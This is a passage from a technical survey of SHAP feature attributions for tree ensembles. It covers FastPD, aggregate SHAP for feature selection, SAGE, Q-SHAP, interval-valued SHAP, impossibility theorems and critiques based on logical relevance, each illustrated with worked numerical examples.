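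The accuracy tests used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.3 and the function $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$. The team trained XGBoost models on 500 or 5,000 rows, 100 times each, and compared the estimated SHAP values of $x_1$ with the model's correct interventional values. FastPD's error fell substantially with more background rows. Path-dependent TreeSHAP's error did not shrink with more data, consistent with the earlier proof that these values may never converge. TreeSHAP did noticeably worse with eight features and pairwise correlations of 0.7.

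FastPD was more accurate than path-dependent TreeSHAP even when the features were uncorrelated. In that case, the two methods' value functions agree as the sample size grows, but path-dependent TreeSHAP estimates the share of rows taking each branch from only the training rows that reach that node, while FastPD uses the whole background sample.

The team then decomposed XGBoost models for 96 real datasets. They measured each component by its average absolute size and compared those that at least one method ranked in its top five. With FastPD on the full data as the reference, the path-dependent components differed by more than 30 per cent on 33 datasets. FastPD differed by that much on 18 datasets with 50 background rows and on 9 with 100. They suggest checking a 100-row sample by comparing its results with those from 200 rows.

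These differences can change how a model is interpreted. In a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, FastPD estimated that the interaction between age and family role slightly raised the output for husbands of prime working age, but was close to zero or slightly negative for wives. The path-dependent method estimated it as zero for both groups. FastPD's estimate is correct for the partial dependence condition, but it describes the model, not the causes of income.

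### How many components to inspect

A complete decomposition can reveal patterns that shorter explanations miss. In a model of bicycle rentals, Hiabu and colleagues found that temperature and hour of the day interacted more strongly on non-working days. This effect involves three features, so a matrix of pairwise interactions would spread it over other entries.

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of components, and an effect of three or more features is hard to plot. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* suggests keeping only main effects and pairs and reporting the average difference between this reduced model and the full one. Herren and colleagues describe a search, adapted from Hooker's work, that adds components in order of size until they account for a chosen share of the output's variance. If reaching that share takes many components, a short summary would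 be misleading.

Evidence from boosted trees supports leaving out interactions among three or more features. Bénard used TreeHFD to approximate XGBoost models on nine real datasets with only main effects and pairwise interactions, and the error was between 0.1 and 3 per cent of the variance of the output. TreeHFD chooses its components partly to fit that output, so a partial dependence decomposition limited to the same terms may have a larger error. The error for a particular person can also be large even when the average error is small.

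Random forests may rely on interactions among many features, as Bordt and von Luxburg found for a forest trained to predict income. However, the number of interactions isn't a reliable measure of how hard a model is to explain. They also examined a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the few most similar training rows. Its decomposition had many large interactions, but a user can understand a prediction by looking at those rows.

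Interactions among many features are also difficult to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction among a chosen number of features. They used between 100 and 1,000,000 samples to estimate each $v(S)$. With enough samples, they could measure an interaction among three features precisely. With seven features, they could reliably detect the interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken an impractical number of samples. When there were too few samples, the estimates showed effects among smaller groups of features that were not in the function.

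## 2020–2026: what averaged attributions say about a feature's importance

Most analysts average the size of each feature's SHAP values over a dataset instead of decomposing the whole model. They rank the features by this mean absolute SHAP and often drop the lowest-ranked ones. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) cite studies of drinking water, invasive trees and concrete strength that use such averages, and point out that the method had no theoretical guarantee. They show that a feature can have a mean absolute SHAP of zero even though the model needs it. A high value also doesn't show that the feature makes the predictions more accurate.

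### Averaging the sizes

In the running example, the two features tie on this score in the interventional game, but A ranks first in the path-dependent game. If the tree split on B first, B would rank first instead, though every prediction would stay the same. An analyst who kept only the top feature would therefore keep A or B depending on the order of the splits.

Averaging the signed values would not measure importance. A's interventional values are 30, 5, −45 and −20, and their average, weighted by the number of rows, is zero, as is B's. In the path-dependent game, the signed averages are 7.5 for A and −7.5 for B. The signed averages of all features must sum to zero over the data that define the average prediction, because the predictions' differences from that average cancel out.

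Taking absolute values loses part of the consistency guarantee. A change to the model that raises a feature's SHAP value from −20 to −10 is consistent, but it halves the absolute value. In the fever and cough example, mean absolute SHAP still ranks the features correctly, unlike Gain and split counts. Both features score 20 in Model A, and in Model B Cough rises to 25 while Fever stays at 20.

*Explainable AI for Trees* tested the score as a way to select features. Lundberg's team simulated 1,000 datasets with 200 independent features, only some of which influenced the outcome, partly through strong interactions among three features. They trained a single tree or an ensemble of ten and ranked the features by each of four scores. If 20 features mattered, for example, they measured the share of those 20 that appeared in each score's top 20.

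Mean absolute SHAP and the average SHAP value of the loss both found more of the true features than Gain or permutation importance. This held for single trees and ensembles, and for interactions based on products and on minimums. The differences had p-values below $10^{-7}$. But the features were independent, so the experiment provides little evidence about correlated data, where the choice of game matters most.

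### A score of zero for a feature the model needs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function of two features for data that lie on a ring. The function clearly varies with the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. To hide the feature's effect, they used a linear program to choose the function's values off the ring, where there are no data.

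A small example shows how this works. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ can each be −1, 0 or 1, and the data consist of the four rows below, all equally common, which surround $(0, 0)$ but don't include it. The model outputs $10X_1$ if $X_2=0$ and $-30X_1$ otherwise. The average output is 0.

| Row $(X_1,X_2)$ | Output | $v(\{X_1\})$ | $v(\{X_2\})$ | Credit to $X_1$ | Credit to $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
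| (1,0) | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| (−1,0) | −10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the row (1,0), hiding $X_2$ gives an output of 10 half the time and −30 the other half, because half of the background rows have $X_2=0$, so the average output is −10. $X_1$ therefore contributes −10 if it is added first and +10 if it is added last, and the two cancel. The output of −30 comes from the combinations (1,1) and (1,−1), which never occur in the data.

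The mean absolute SHAP is 0 for $X_1$ and 5 for $X_2$, so an analyst who selects features by this measure would drop $X_1$. Because $X_2$ is 0 in both of the first two rows, any model without $X_1$ would have to give those rows the same prediction.

The example proves that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common. A single regression tree fitted to these four rows would never output −30, because each leaf's output is an average of training outcomes. A boosted tree model can produce outputs outside the range of the training outcomes because it adds the outputs of its trees together.

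### When a small average justifies removal

Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if SHAP values are computed across the "extended support", which contains every combination of values that the features take separately. In the example, these are all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1. A feature's interventional SHAP values are zero throughout the extended support if and only if the model's output never depends on that feature there.

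With two features, the proof takes only a few lines. If the SHAP value of $X_1$ is zero for every combination, the Shapley formula gives

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v(\emptyset)+v(\{X_2\})-v(\{X_1\}).$$

Averaging both sides over the background values of $X_2$ turns the left side into $v(\{X_1\})$ and the right side into a constant minus $v(\{X_1\})$. So $v(\{X_1\})$ must be constant, which leaves $f$ depending only on $x_2$. The averaging step needs the equation to hold for every combination, so zeros on the real data alone are not enough. For more features, the proof uses Lie algebras, a tool for studying operations whose order matters.

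In practice, the remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing and averaging the SHAP values. This breaks the dependence between features, which produces rows from the extended support. In the four-row example, with enough shuffled data, $X_1$ has a SHAP value of 20 or −20 in a quarter of the rows, so its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 5, the same as that of $X_2$.

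Real scores are rarely exactly zero, so the team also proved an approximate version. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP on the extended distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below $M^2\varepsilon$, where $M$ is the number of features. This bound is loose. A constant prediction of 0.5 already has an error of at most 0.25, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.0025 with 10 features, or about 0.00004 with 79. The error is also an average over shuffled data and can be larger on real rows.

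These theorems apply to the interventional game. Another theorem covers KernelSHAP and adds a term for sampling error. None of them covers path-dependent values. To use the remedy with trees, an analyst would need to run interventional TreeSHAP with shuffled rows as both the background data and the rows to explain.

A feature can have a high score without being necessary. In the earlier case where A and B are always equal and the model returns 100 times A, A has a mean absolute SHAP value of 50, yet B could replace it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for choosing features, and offer theirs as a correction for people who already use SHAP to choose them.

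### Importance for the output and for accuracy

Mean absolute SHAP measures how far a feature moves the output, whether or not this improves the prediction. Suppose we extend the running example with a tree that adds 5 to the output if a random feature C is 1 and subtracts 5 if C is 0. C's SHAP value is then 5 or −5 in every row, so its mean absolute SHAP is 5. But if the true outcomes are still 100 for (1,1) and 0 otherwise, adding this tree raises the mean squared error from 0 to 25.

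In 2020, Ian Covert, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed SAGE, which divides a model's accuracy among its features instead of its output. In the definition that Sutera and colleagues give, the value of a coalition is the amount by which knowing its features reduces the model's expected loss:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss with no features known}\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{loss with } S \text{ known}\bigr].$$

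In the running example, the mean squared error falls from 2,400 when neither feature is known to 0 when both are. A and B play the same role, so each receives 1,200 in both the interventional and the conditional game. If we add the tree that splits on C, C receives −25. Unlike permutation scores, SAGE values add up to the total reduction in error.

SAGE works with any model and estimates its values by sampling. In theory, it uses the conditional game, but the software uses the interventional one because conditional distributions are hard to sample from. SPVIM, a related method by Brian Williamson and Jean Feng, also tests whether a feature's importance is statistically significant.

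### Gain for a single row

Gain also measures how much features reduce error, and Sutera and colleagues found a way to divide it among individual rows. Their local impurity importance follows one row and credits each split's feature with the impurity of the node minus the impurity of the child the row enters:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_i(x)=\sum_{\substack{n\ \text{on the row's path}\\ n\ \text{splits on}\ i}}\bigl[I(n)-I(n^{+})\bigr].$$

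An ensemble's score is the average over its trees. The calculation follows the same path as the Saabas method but uses impurities instead of average outputs, so it takes little more computation than a prediction. The score can be negative because a row may enter a child node whose outcomes are more mixed than the parent's.

In the running example, the variance is 2,400 at the root, 1,600 at the node that splits on B, and 0 at every leaf. The last two columns average the scores from this tree and from one that splits on B first:

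| Row (A, B) | A, this tree | B, this tree | A, both trees | B, both trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 800 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| (1,0) | 800 | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| (0,1) | 2,400 | 0 | 2,000 | 400 |
| (0,0) | 2,400 | 0 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Weighted average | 1,600 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

For this tree, the averages are the Gain scores of 1,600 and 800. For both trees, they are the SAGE values.

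Sutera and colleagues proved that the local scores are Shapley values when the features are categorical, the trees are fully developed and choose their splits at random, and both the number of trees and the amount of data are infinite. In the corresponding game, the value of a set of features $S$ is the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome when we learn the row's values for those features. They measured uncertainty by entropy, but say that the results extend to other impurity measures and to numerical outcomes.

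Under the same conditions, Gain matches SAGE if SAGE explains the best possible classifier, uses the conditional game, and measures loss by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. The team compared the two on recognising digits from the seven segments of an electronic display. With 1,000 trees, Gain and SAGE gave very similar scores. The scores stayed close when the trees chose their splits less randomly, but both methods then gave more credit to two of the segments and less to the others.

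### Dividing R-squared among the features

For boosted trees, the Q-SHAP method divides a model's $R^2$ among its features without sampling. $R^2$ is a measure of accuracy, the share of the outcome's variation that the model accounts for. The method first appeared in *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees* (2024), and *qshap* (Jiang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes software for XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost models.

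For a row with outcome $y$, the squared error when only the features in $S$ are known is

$$(y-v(S))^2=y^2-2y\,v(S)+v(S)^2,$$

where $v$ is the path-dependent game. The term $y^2$ is the same for every coalition. The middle term needs only ordinary SHAP values, which leaves $v(S)^2$. If $\psi_i$ is the Shapley value of this squared game, feature $i$ reduces the row's error by $2y\phi_i-\psi_i$. Adding up these reductions over all rows and dividing by the total variation gives the feature's share of $R^2$.

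For the squared game, Q-SHAP expands the square of a single tree's sum over leaves into one term for every pair of leaves. Each term is still a product with one factor per feature, so the method can group coalitions by size, as TreeSHAP does. With $L^2$ pairs instead of $L$ leaves, it takes $O(L^2D^2)$ steps per tree and row. For a full tree of depth 6, that is 64 times TreeSHAP's bound.

Only one leaf in the running example has a nonzero output, so the only pair of leaves that contributes is that leaf with itself. For the row (1,1), the squared game has the values 1,600 for no features, 6,400 for A alone, 2,500 for B alone and 10,000 for both. A's Shapley value in this game is 6,150, so A reduces the squared error by 2 × 100 × 45 − 6,150 = 2,850. B reduces it by 750, and the total of 3,600 is the squared difference between 100 and the average of 40. Over all 100 rows, A receives 59 per cent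 of $R^2$ and B 41 per cent. These shares would swap if the tree split on B first.

Squaring the output of a whole ensemble would also create pairs of leaves from different trees. Q-SHAP avoids this by following the order of training. If $r$ is a row's error before a new tree and $g$ is what the tree adds to the prediction, the squared error changes by

$$(r-g)^2-r^2=g^2-2rg.$$

This involves only the new tree and the error so far, so the method can divide each change separately and add up the results.

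However, this means the order of the trees affects how Q-SHAP divides $R^2$. Suppose features A and B are always equal, the outcome is 2 when both are 1 and −2 when both are 0, and the two cases are equally common. The first tree splits on A and the second on B, and each adds 1 or −1 to the prediction. The first tree reduces the squared error from 4 to 1 and the second from 1 to 0, so Q-SHAP gives A 75 per cent of $R^2$ and B 25 per cent. If we hid a feature from the whole ensemble at once, each tree alone would reduce the error from 4 to 1, and the two features would share $R^2$ equally.

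Jiang and colleagues also developed a faster version for CatBoost's trees, which use the same test at every node on a level. In such a tree, all rows that reach the same leaf have the same Shapley values, so the program calculates them at most once per leaf. With 100 trees of depth 6, it took about 0.09 seconds for 1,000 rows and 0.14 seconds for 100,000, less time than training the model. Across different depths and sample sizes, it was 27 to 591 times as fast as the general method, with practically identical results.

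In an example with California house prices, an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth two had an $R^2$ of 0.765. Median income accounted for 0.466 of this, proximity to the ocean for 0.115, longitude for 0.067 and latitude for 0.059. The other five features shared the remaining 0.057. Jiang and colleagues calculated these shares on the training data, so they may include some credit for fitting noise.

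### Credit for noise

A feature with many distinct values gives the training algorithm many possible splits, and some of them will separate the outcomes by chance. Gain includes these chance improvements in the feature's importance, especially in deep trees with small leaves. SHAP values have a similar bias. They correctly reflect the model's use of the feature, but they will mislead someone who wants to know what influences the outcome.

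One remedy is to calculate the scores on rows not used to train the tree. Each tree in a random forest is trained on a random sample that leaves out some rows, and in 2019 Xiao Li and colleagues used these "out-of-bag" rows to correct Gain. Loecher later proposed corrections for SHAP values. One shrinks a feature's SHAP values according to how well the values from the training sample agree with those from other data, and another uses the out-of-bag rows.

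Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, try to detect unreliable SHAP values without new data or retraining. In a classification tree, a leaf's output is the share of its training rows that belong to the predicted class. If $n$ of a leaf's $N$ rows belong to the class and we add $m$ imaginary rows whose class is unknown, the output could range from $n/(N+m)$ to $(n+m)/(N+m)$. The user chooses the total number of imaginary rows, and the method calculates how far they could move each SHAP value.

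This is easy to calculate because the tree's splits and the background data stay fixed, which makes each SHAP value a weighted sum of the leaves' outputs. In the running example, let $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ be the outputs of the leaves with 40, 10 and 50 rows, read as percentages. For the row (1,1), the interventional values are

$$\phi_A=0.3w_1+0.2w_2-0.5w_3,\qquad \phi_B=0.3w_1-0.3w_2.$$

With two imaginary rows, A's value of 30 becomes an interval from 28.1 to 33.3, and B's value becomes an interval from 25 to 30. The leaf with 10 rows is the most sensitive. If both imaginary rows fall in that leaf and belong to the class, its output rises from 0 to 2/12, or about 17 per cent, which raises A's value to 33.3 and lowers B's to 25.

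In a larger tree, the method places the imaginary rows one at a time, putting each where it changes the SHAP value most. This finds the worst case for a single tree, because each additional row in a leaf has less effect than the one before. For forests, the method gives an interval that may be wider than necessary. A milder version averages over random placements and gives narrower intervals.

A decision tree predicted that one patient did not have diabetes. For that prediction, the SHAP values of glucose and body mass index had sizes of 0.137 and 0.130. With two imaginary rows, their worst-case intervals overlapped, so it was uncertain which ranked first. Both intervals were well above that of age, the next feature, so glucose and body mass index were clearly the top two.

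Zhu and colleagues compared the widths of these intervals with how much the SHAP values varied when the models were retrained on 100 random resamples. Across four datasets, the average rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests but only 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. The widths are therefore a fair guide to which values in a forest are least stable. However, the correlation does not show whether the intervals are wide enough, and the intervals do not account for changes to the splits.

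To reduce the credit given to noise, the team replaced each SHAP value with the smallest absolute value in its interval and averaged the results. They tested this score on 2,000 simulated rows with 50 features, five of which influenced the outcome, and measured how often a randomly chosen informative feature scored higher than a randomly chosen uninformative one. The rate was 0.82 for ordinary SHAP values, 0.83 for the new score, 0.79 for Loecher's shrinkage and 0.85 for the out-of-bag version.

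An improvement of 0.01 over five repetitions is weak evidence that the intervals remove the bias. Zhu and colleagues say that their score measures stability and does not test whether a feature's credit carries over to new data. A noise feature that splits large leaves can have narrow intervals and still be useless for prediction.

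## 2019–2026: tests of whether the attributions are useful

SHAP values can be exact for the chosen game and still be of little use. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would change the decision, an analyst may want a ranking of the features, and a doctor may want explanations that improve their decisions. A method can serve one of these purposes and fail at another, so each needs its own test.

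### Predicting the effect of a change

Raising a feature that has a positive SHAP value does not always raise the output, as two small trees show. Each uses a single feature with five equally common values, and the row to explain has the value 3.

| Feature value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average output | SHAP value at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of tree P | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 20 | +10 |
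| Output of tree Q | 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | +10 |

With one feature, the SHAP value is the output minus the average output, whichever game we choose. Moving the feature from 3 to 4 raises the output of tree P by 10 and lowers the output of tree Q by 10. Someone who sees only the SHAP value has to give the same answer for both trees, so any rule that is right about one is wrong about the other and does no better than chance across the two.

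Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result for every attribution method that satisfies local accuracy and a form of linearity. The linearity condition requires that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP values have both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.

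The proof takes any behaviour near the row being explained and any attribution, and constructs a model that has both. It can do this because the attribution depends on the model's average output, which can be shifted by changing the output far from the row. Two models can therefore behave in opposite ways near the row and still have the same attribution. If a rule uses only the attribution to tell the two behaviours apart, its worst-case chances of being right about each add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

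The theorem assumes that the possible models include piecewise linear functions, which trees with constant leaves can't represent exactly, though trees P and Q get the same effect with steps. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often SHAP values mislead people about ordinary models. For one simple family of curves, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the local slope at least a quarter of the time. For linear models, the attributions do reveal the effect of a change.

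Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient, the model's slope at the explained row, reliably detects whether a small enough change in a feature affects the output. Sarpong and Commey describe the result more broadly than this finding supports, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The gradient doesn't help with trees, though, because a tree's output is flat between thresholds, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

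Their experiments used neural networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test rows for each. They tested whether a feature's attribution showed which direction of change in the feature raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each row, varying the feature by up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing on both questions. Simpler local methods sometimes did better on tables, but no method did much better than chance on images.

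A SHAP value near zero is no safer to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated benefit of a treatment. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the values. Bilodeau and colleagues propose changing the feature and running the model again, which takes little compute for a tree ensemble.

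### Ranking features by hiding them

For real data, there is no known correct ranking of the features to check explanations against, and explanation methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Many tests therefore hide features and observe the output. If a method has found the features that raise a prediction, hiding all the others should leave the output high.

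The benchmark in *Explainable AI for Trees* compared eight explanation methods on three types of model. Of its 21 metrics, 18 hide features, one for each combination of these options:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| What happens to the top-ranked features | The test keeps them and hides the rest, or hides them and keeps the rest |
| How the test ranks the features | By how much they raise the output, by how much they lower it, or by the size of their effect |
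| What replaces a hidden value | The feature's average, values from random training rows, or an estimate based on the remaining features |

When the ranking is by size, the test measures the model's accuracy instead of its output. For each of these metrics, the team hid 11 different shares of the features in 100 test rows, repeated this with ten models trained on different splits of the data, and calculated the area under the resulting curve. The other three metrics are running time, local accuracy and consistency.

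TreeSHAP had the best overall performance on all three datasets, but only the kidney data had results for all 21 metrics. The other two datasets were simulated, with 60 features each, and had results for 13. The published charts also rescale each metric so that the best method is at the top of the range and the worst at the bottom, which can make a trivial difference look large.

Some of the metrics favour SHAP by design. Local accuracy and consistency are two of the properties that define Shapley values, and the team scored consistency from each method's theoretical guarantees without measuring it. Replacing hidden values with those from random training rows estimates $v(S)$ in the interventional game, so a method that averages contributions to $v(S)$ has an advantage in tests of which features make $v(S)$ large.

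The advantage is clearest with two features. The difference between their Shapley values is exactly $v(\{A\})-v(\{B\})$, so the feature with the higher Shapley value always scores higher on a test that keeps one feature and uses the same game. In the running example, the feature the tree splits on first therefore scores higher on a test based on the path-dependent game, while the two features tie on a test based on the interventional game.

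The benchmark is not completely circular, because none of its three ways of replacing hidden values uses the path-dependent game. Estimating those values from the remaining features also avoids many unrealistic combinations. But Lundberg's team acknowledged that this favors methods that credit correlated features, so the choice of metric raises the same dispute as the choice of game.

Simulated outcomes avoid the problem because the right answer is known. In one experiment, Lundberg's team took the real features of the mortality data and generated outcomes that depended only on age and body mass index. They made the effect of body mass index increasingly curved across 11 datasets, then added up the SHAP values of the irrelevant features. This total grew with the curvature for a linear model, while boosted trees used only age and body mass index. The result supports explaining a flexible model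 instead of a simple but poorly fitting one, but it doesn't show that SHAP explains the flexible model better than other methods do.

### Optimising the ranking directly

Li and colleagues, who developed TreeGrad-Shap, asked whether Shapley values are the best way to rank features even when the test uses the same game. They scored rankings by insertion and deletion. Insertion reveals features one by one from the top of the ranking and averages $v(S)$ over the steps, so a higher score is better. Deletion hides features in the same order and averages $v(S)$ for those that remain, so a lower score is better.

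When features are substitutes, a Shapley ranking can be a suboptimal order for revealing them. Suppose a model adds 60 if A or B is 1 and another 20 if C is 1, and we explain the row (1,1,1) against the background row (0,0,0). The Shapley values of A, B and C are 30, 30 and 20. Revealing the features in that order gives outputs of 60, 60 and 80, an average of 66.7. Revealing C before B gives 60, 80 and 80, an average of 73.3, because B adds nothing once A is revealed. But hiding features in this second order gives a worse deletion score, 73.3 instead of 60, because B still contributes the 60 points after A and C are hidden.

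To balance the two tests, Li and colleagues look for a set of features that gives a high output when known, while the remaining features give a low one:

$$\text{maximise}\quad D(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(N\setminus S)\bigr].$$

They prove that a linear attribution can't reliably solve this problem. With more than three features, there are always two sets for which no rule based on the attributions can do better than chance, in the worst case, at telling which has the higher $D$. The reason is that a game has $2^M$ values and an attribution only $M$, so many different games share the same attributions. For Shapley values, three features are enough to see this:

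| Number of features known | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| One | 10 | −10 |
| Two | −10 | 10 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |

In game 1, a feature contributes 10 if it arrives first, −20 if it arrives second and 10 if it arrives third. Game 2 reverses these signs, so the average contribution is zero in both games. Yet $D$ is 10 for A alone and −10 for A and B together in game 1, and the opposite in game 2. By linearity, we could add either game to a third game without changing the third game's Shapley values. The proof shows only that such pairs exist, so Shapley values may still separate most pairs of sets correctly.

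Li and colleagues' method, TreeGrad-Ranker, searches directly for a good set of features. It gives every feature a probability of being known, starting at one half, and repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to increase the expected value of $D$. A feature's score is how strongly its probability affects that expected value, averaged over all the steps. With a single step, the scores are the Banzhaf values. Each step takes time proportional to the number of leaves.

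The scores satisfy the symmetry and dummy axioms but not linearity, so an ensemble's scores are generally not the sum of its trees' scores. They also don't satisfy local accuracy in general, so they are suitable for ranking features but not for dividing up a prediction.

The tests compared TreeGrad-Ranker with Banzhaf values, a greedy search and nine weighted Shapley values from one family, including the ordinary Shapley value, on nine datasets with 200 rows each. According to the discussion of the results, TreeGrad-Ranker did significantly better on insertion and was competitive on deletion for single decision trees. The abstract reports significantly better performance on both. The paper shows the gains as curves but gives no summary number for their size. The weighted Shapley value that did best on insertion was often not the best on deletion.

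These tests favour TreeGrad-Ranker for the same reason that the 2019 benchmark favours SHAP. They measure success in the path-dependent game, which is the game the method optimises. A better score could therefore partly reflect the order of a tree's splits. The boosted models in the experiments also had only five trees each, while hundreds are common in practice.

### Features that a decision does not need

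Another way to judge attributions is to compare them with a logical definition of relevance, as Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) do in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They look for sets of features whose values guarantee a classifier's decision, whatever values the other features take. A set is minimal if removing any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant to the decision if it belongs to at least one minimal set, and irrelevant otherwise.

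One of their examples has three features, each 0 or 1, with all combinations equally likely. If $x_1=1$, the classifier returns the value of $x_2$, and if $x_1=0$, it returns the value of $x_3$. For the row (1,0,1), the decision is 0. Knowing that $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ guarantees this, and no other minimal set does, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. With the outputs multiplied by 100, the game is:

| Known features | Expected output | Is the decision guaranteed? |
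|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | No |
| $x_1$ | 50 | No |
| $x_2$ | 25 | No |
| $x_3$ | 75 | No |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 0 | Yes |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 50 | No |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 50 | No |
| All three | 0 | Yes |

Learning $x_3$ raises the expected output by 25 when no other feature is known or only $x_2$ is known, and has no effect otherwise. These cases have Shapley weights of 1/3 and 1/6, so $x_3$ receives 12.5 even though it is irrelevant. The relevant features $x_1$ and $x_2$ receive −25 and −37.5. For the row (1,1,1), $x_1$ is relevant, but its positive and negative contributions cancel, so its Shapley value is zero.

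An irrelevant feature can even outrank the relevant ones. Suppose a classifier with four features outputs 100 if $x_4=1$ and exactly two of the other three are 1, and otherwise outputs 0. For the row (1,1,1,1), the first three values guarantee an output of 0, and $x_4$ is irrelevant. But $x_4$ has a Shapley value of about 17.2, compared with about −12.0 for each relevant feature. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such reversals also occur in a more general construction. Huang and Marques-Silva searched functions of three and four features and described the problems as not at all uncommon.

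One possible reply is that the two standards apply to different questions. When we know nothing else, learning that $x_3=1$ does make an output of 100 more likely. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that attributions have meaning only relative to the game that defines them. But the conflict remains under all three usual games. The interventional and conditional games agree because the features are independent here, and the path-dependent game gives the same values for a tree that splits on $x_1$ first.

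A game based on guarantees removes this problem. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if knowing the features in $S$ guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. An irrelevant feature is then a dummy and receives zero. A relevant feature receives a positive amount, because it never lowers $v(S)$ and raises it for at least one coalition. For the row (1,0,1), the Shapley values become 1/2 for $x_1$, 1/2 for $x_2$ and 0 for $x_3$. However, this game gives a feature no credit for making a decision more likely without guaranteeing it, even if the probability rises from 50 to 99 per cent.

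Eject, the game that stops at the first hidden split, also gives $x_3$ zero for the row (1,0,1), because the row's path never tests $x_3$. But Eject isn't a general solution, because it still gives $x_3$ zero for the row (1,1,1), where $x_3$ is relevant because knowing $x_2$ and $x_3$ guarantees the decision.

Huang and Marques-Silva proposed scoring features by how often they appear in the minimal sets, with more weight on smaller sets, though the number of such sets can grow exponentially. They also doubted that anyone could repair the Shapley value by changing the game and still compute it quickly, because deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete for a broad class of logical circuits. That argument does not apply to single decision trees, where polynomial-time algorithms can decide relevance.

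### Asking people to assign the credit

*Explainable AI for Trees* also compared attributions with human judgement. The team asked 33 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to explain a "sickness score" for patients with different combinations of fever, cough and headache. The 12 scenarios covered four simple models, with three patients for each. In every model, fever and cough each added 2 points and headache was not used. Three of the models also added 6 points for certain combinations, such as having both fever and cough.

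Participants could divide the score among the symptoms however they liked. The team took the most popular answer in each scenario as the human consensus and measured how far each method's attributions were from it. The methods based on Shapley values agreed with the consensus in all 12 scenarios, while the Saabas method differed from it in several scenarios with interactions.

The scenarios are too simple to support SHAP over many alternatives. Fever and cough play the same role in every model, so they should get equal credit when a patient has both. If the score is 10 with both symptoms, 2 with either one and 0 with neither, the Shapley values are 5 each, which is also what most people would guess. Banzhaf values would have done just as well, since only two features matter. The features were independent in the background data, so the study couldn't show whether people prefer the interventional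 or the conditional game. It also doesn't report how many participants chose an answer other than the most popular one.

More importantly, the participants produced explanations but did not use any to make a decision. People might find a SHAP value of +10 intuitive for both tree P and tree Q but still give an applicant the wrong advice about one of the trees. The hospital monitoring experiment came closer to practical use, but it had no comparison group working without the plots.

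A controlled study would randomly assign people to see a prediction alone, the prediction with its SHAP values, or the prediction with a tool for changing features and rerunning the model. It would compare their decisions with the true outcomes. Cases where the model is wrong would be especially informative, since a convincing explanation could make people more likely to accept the error.
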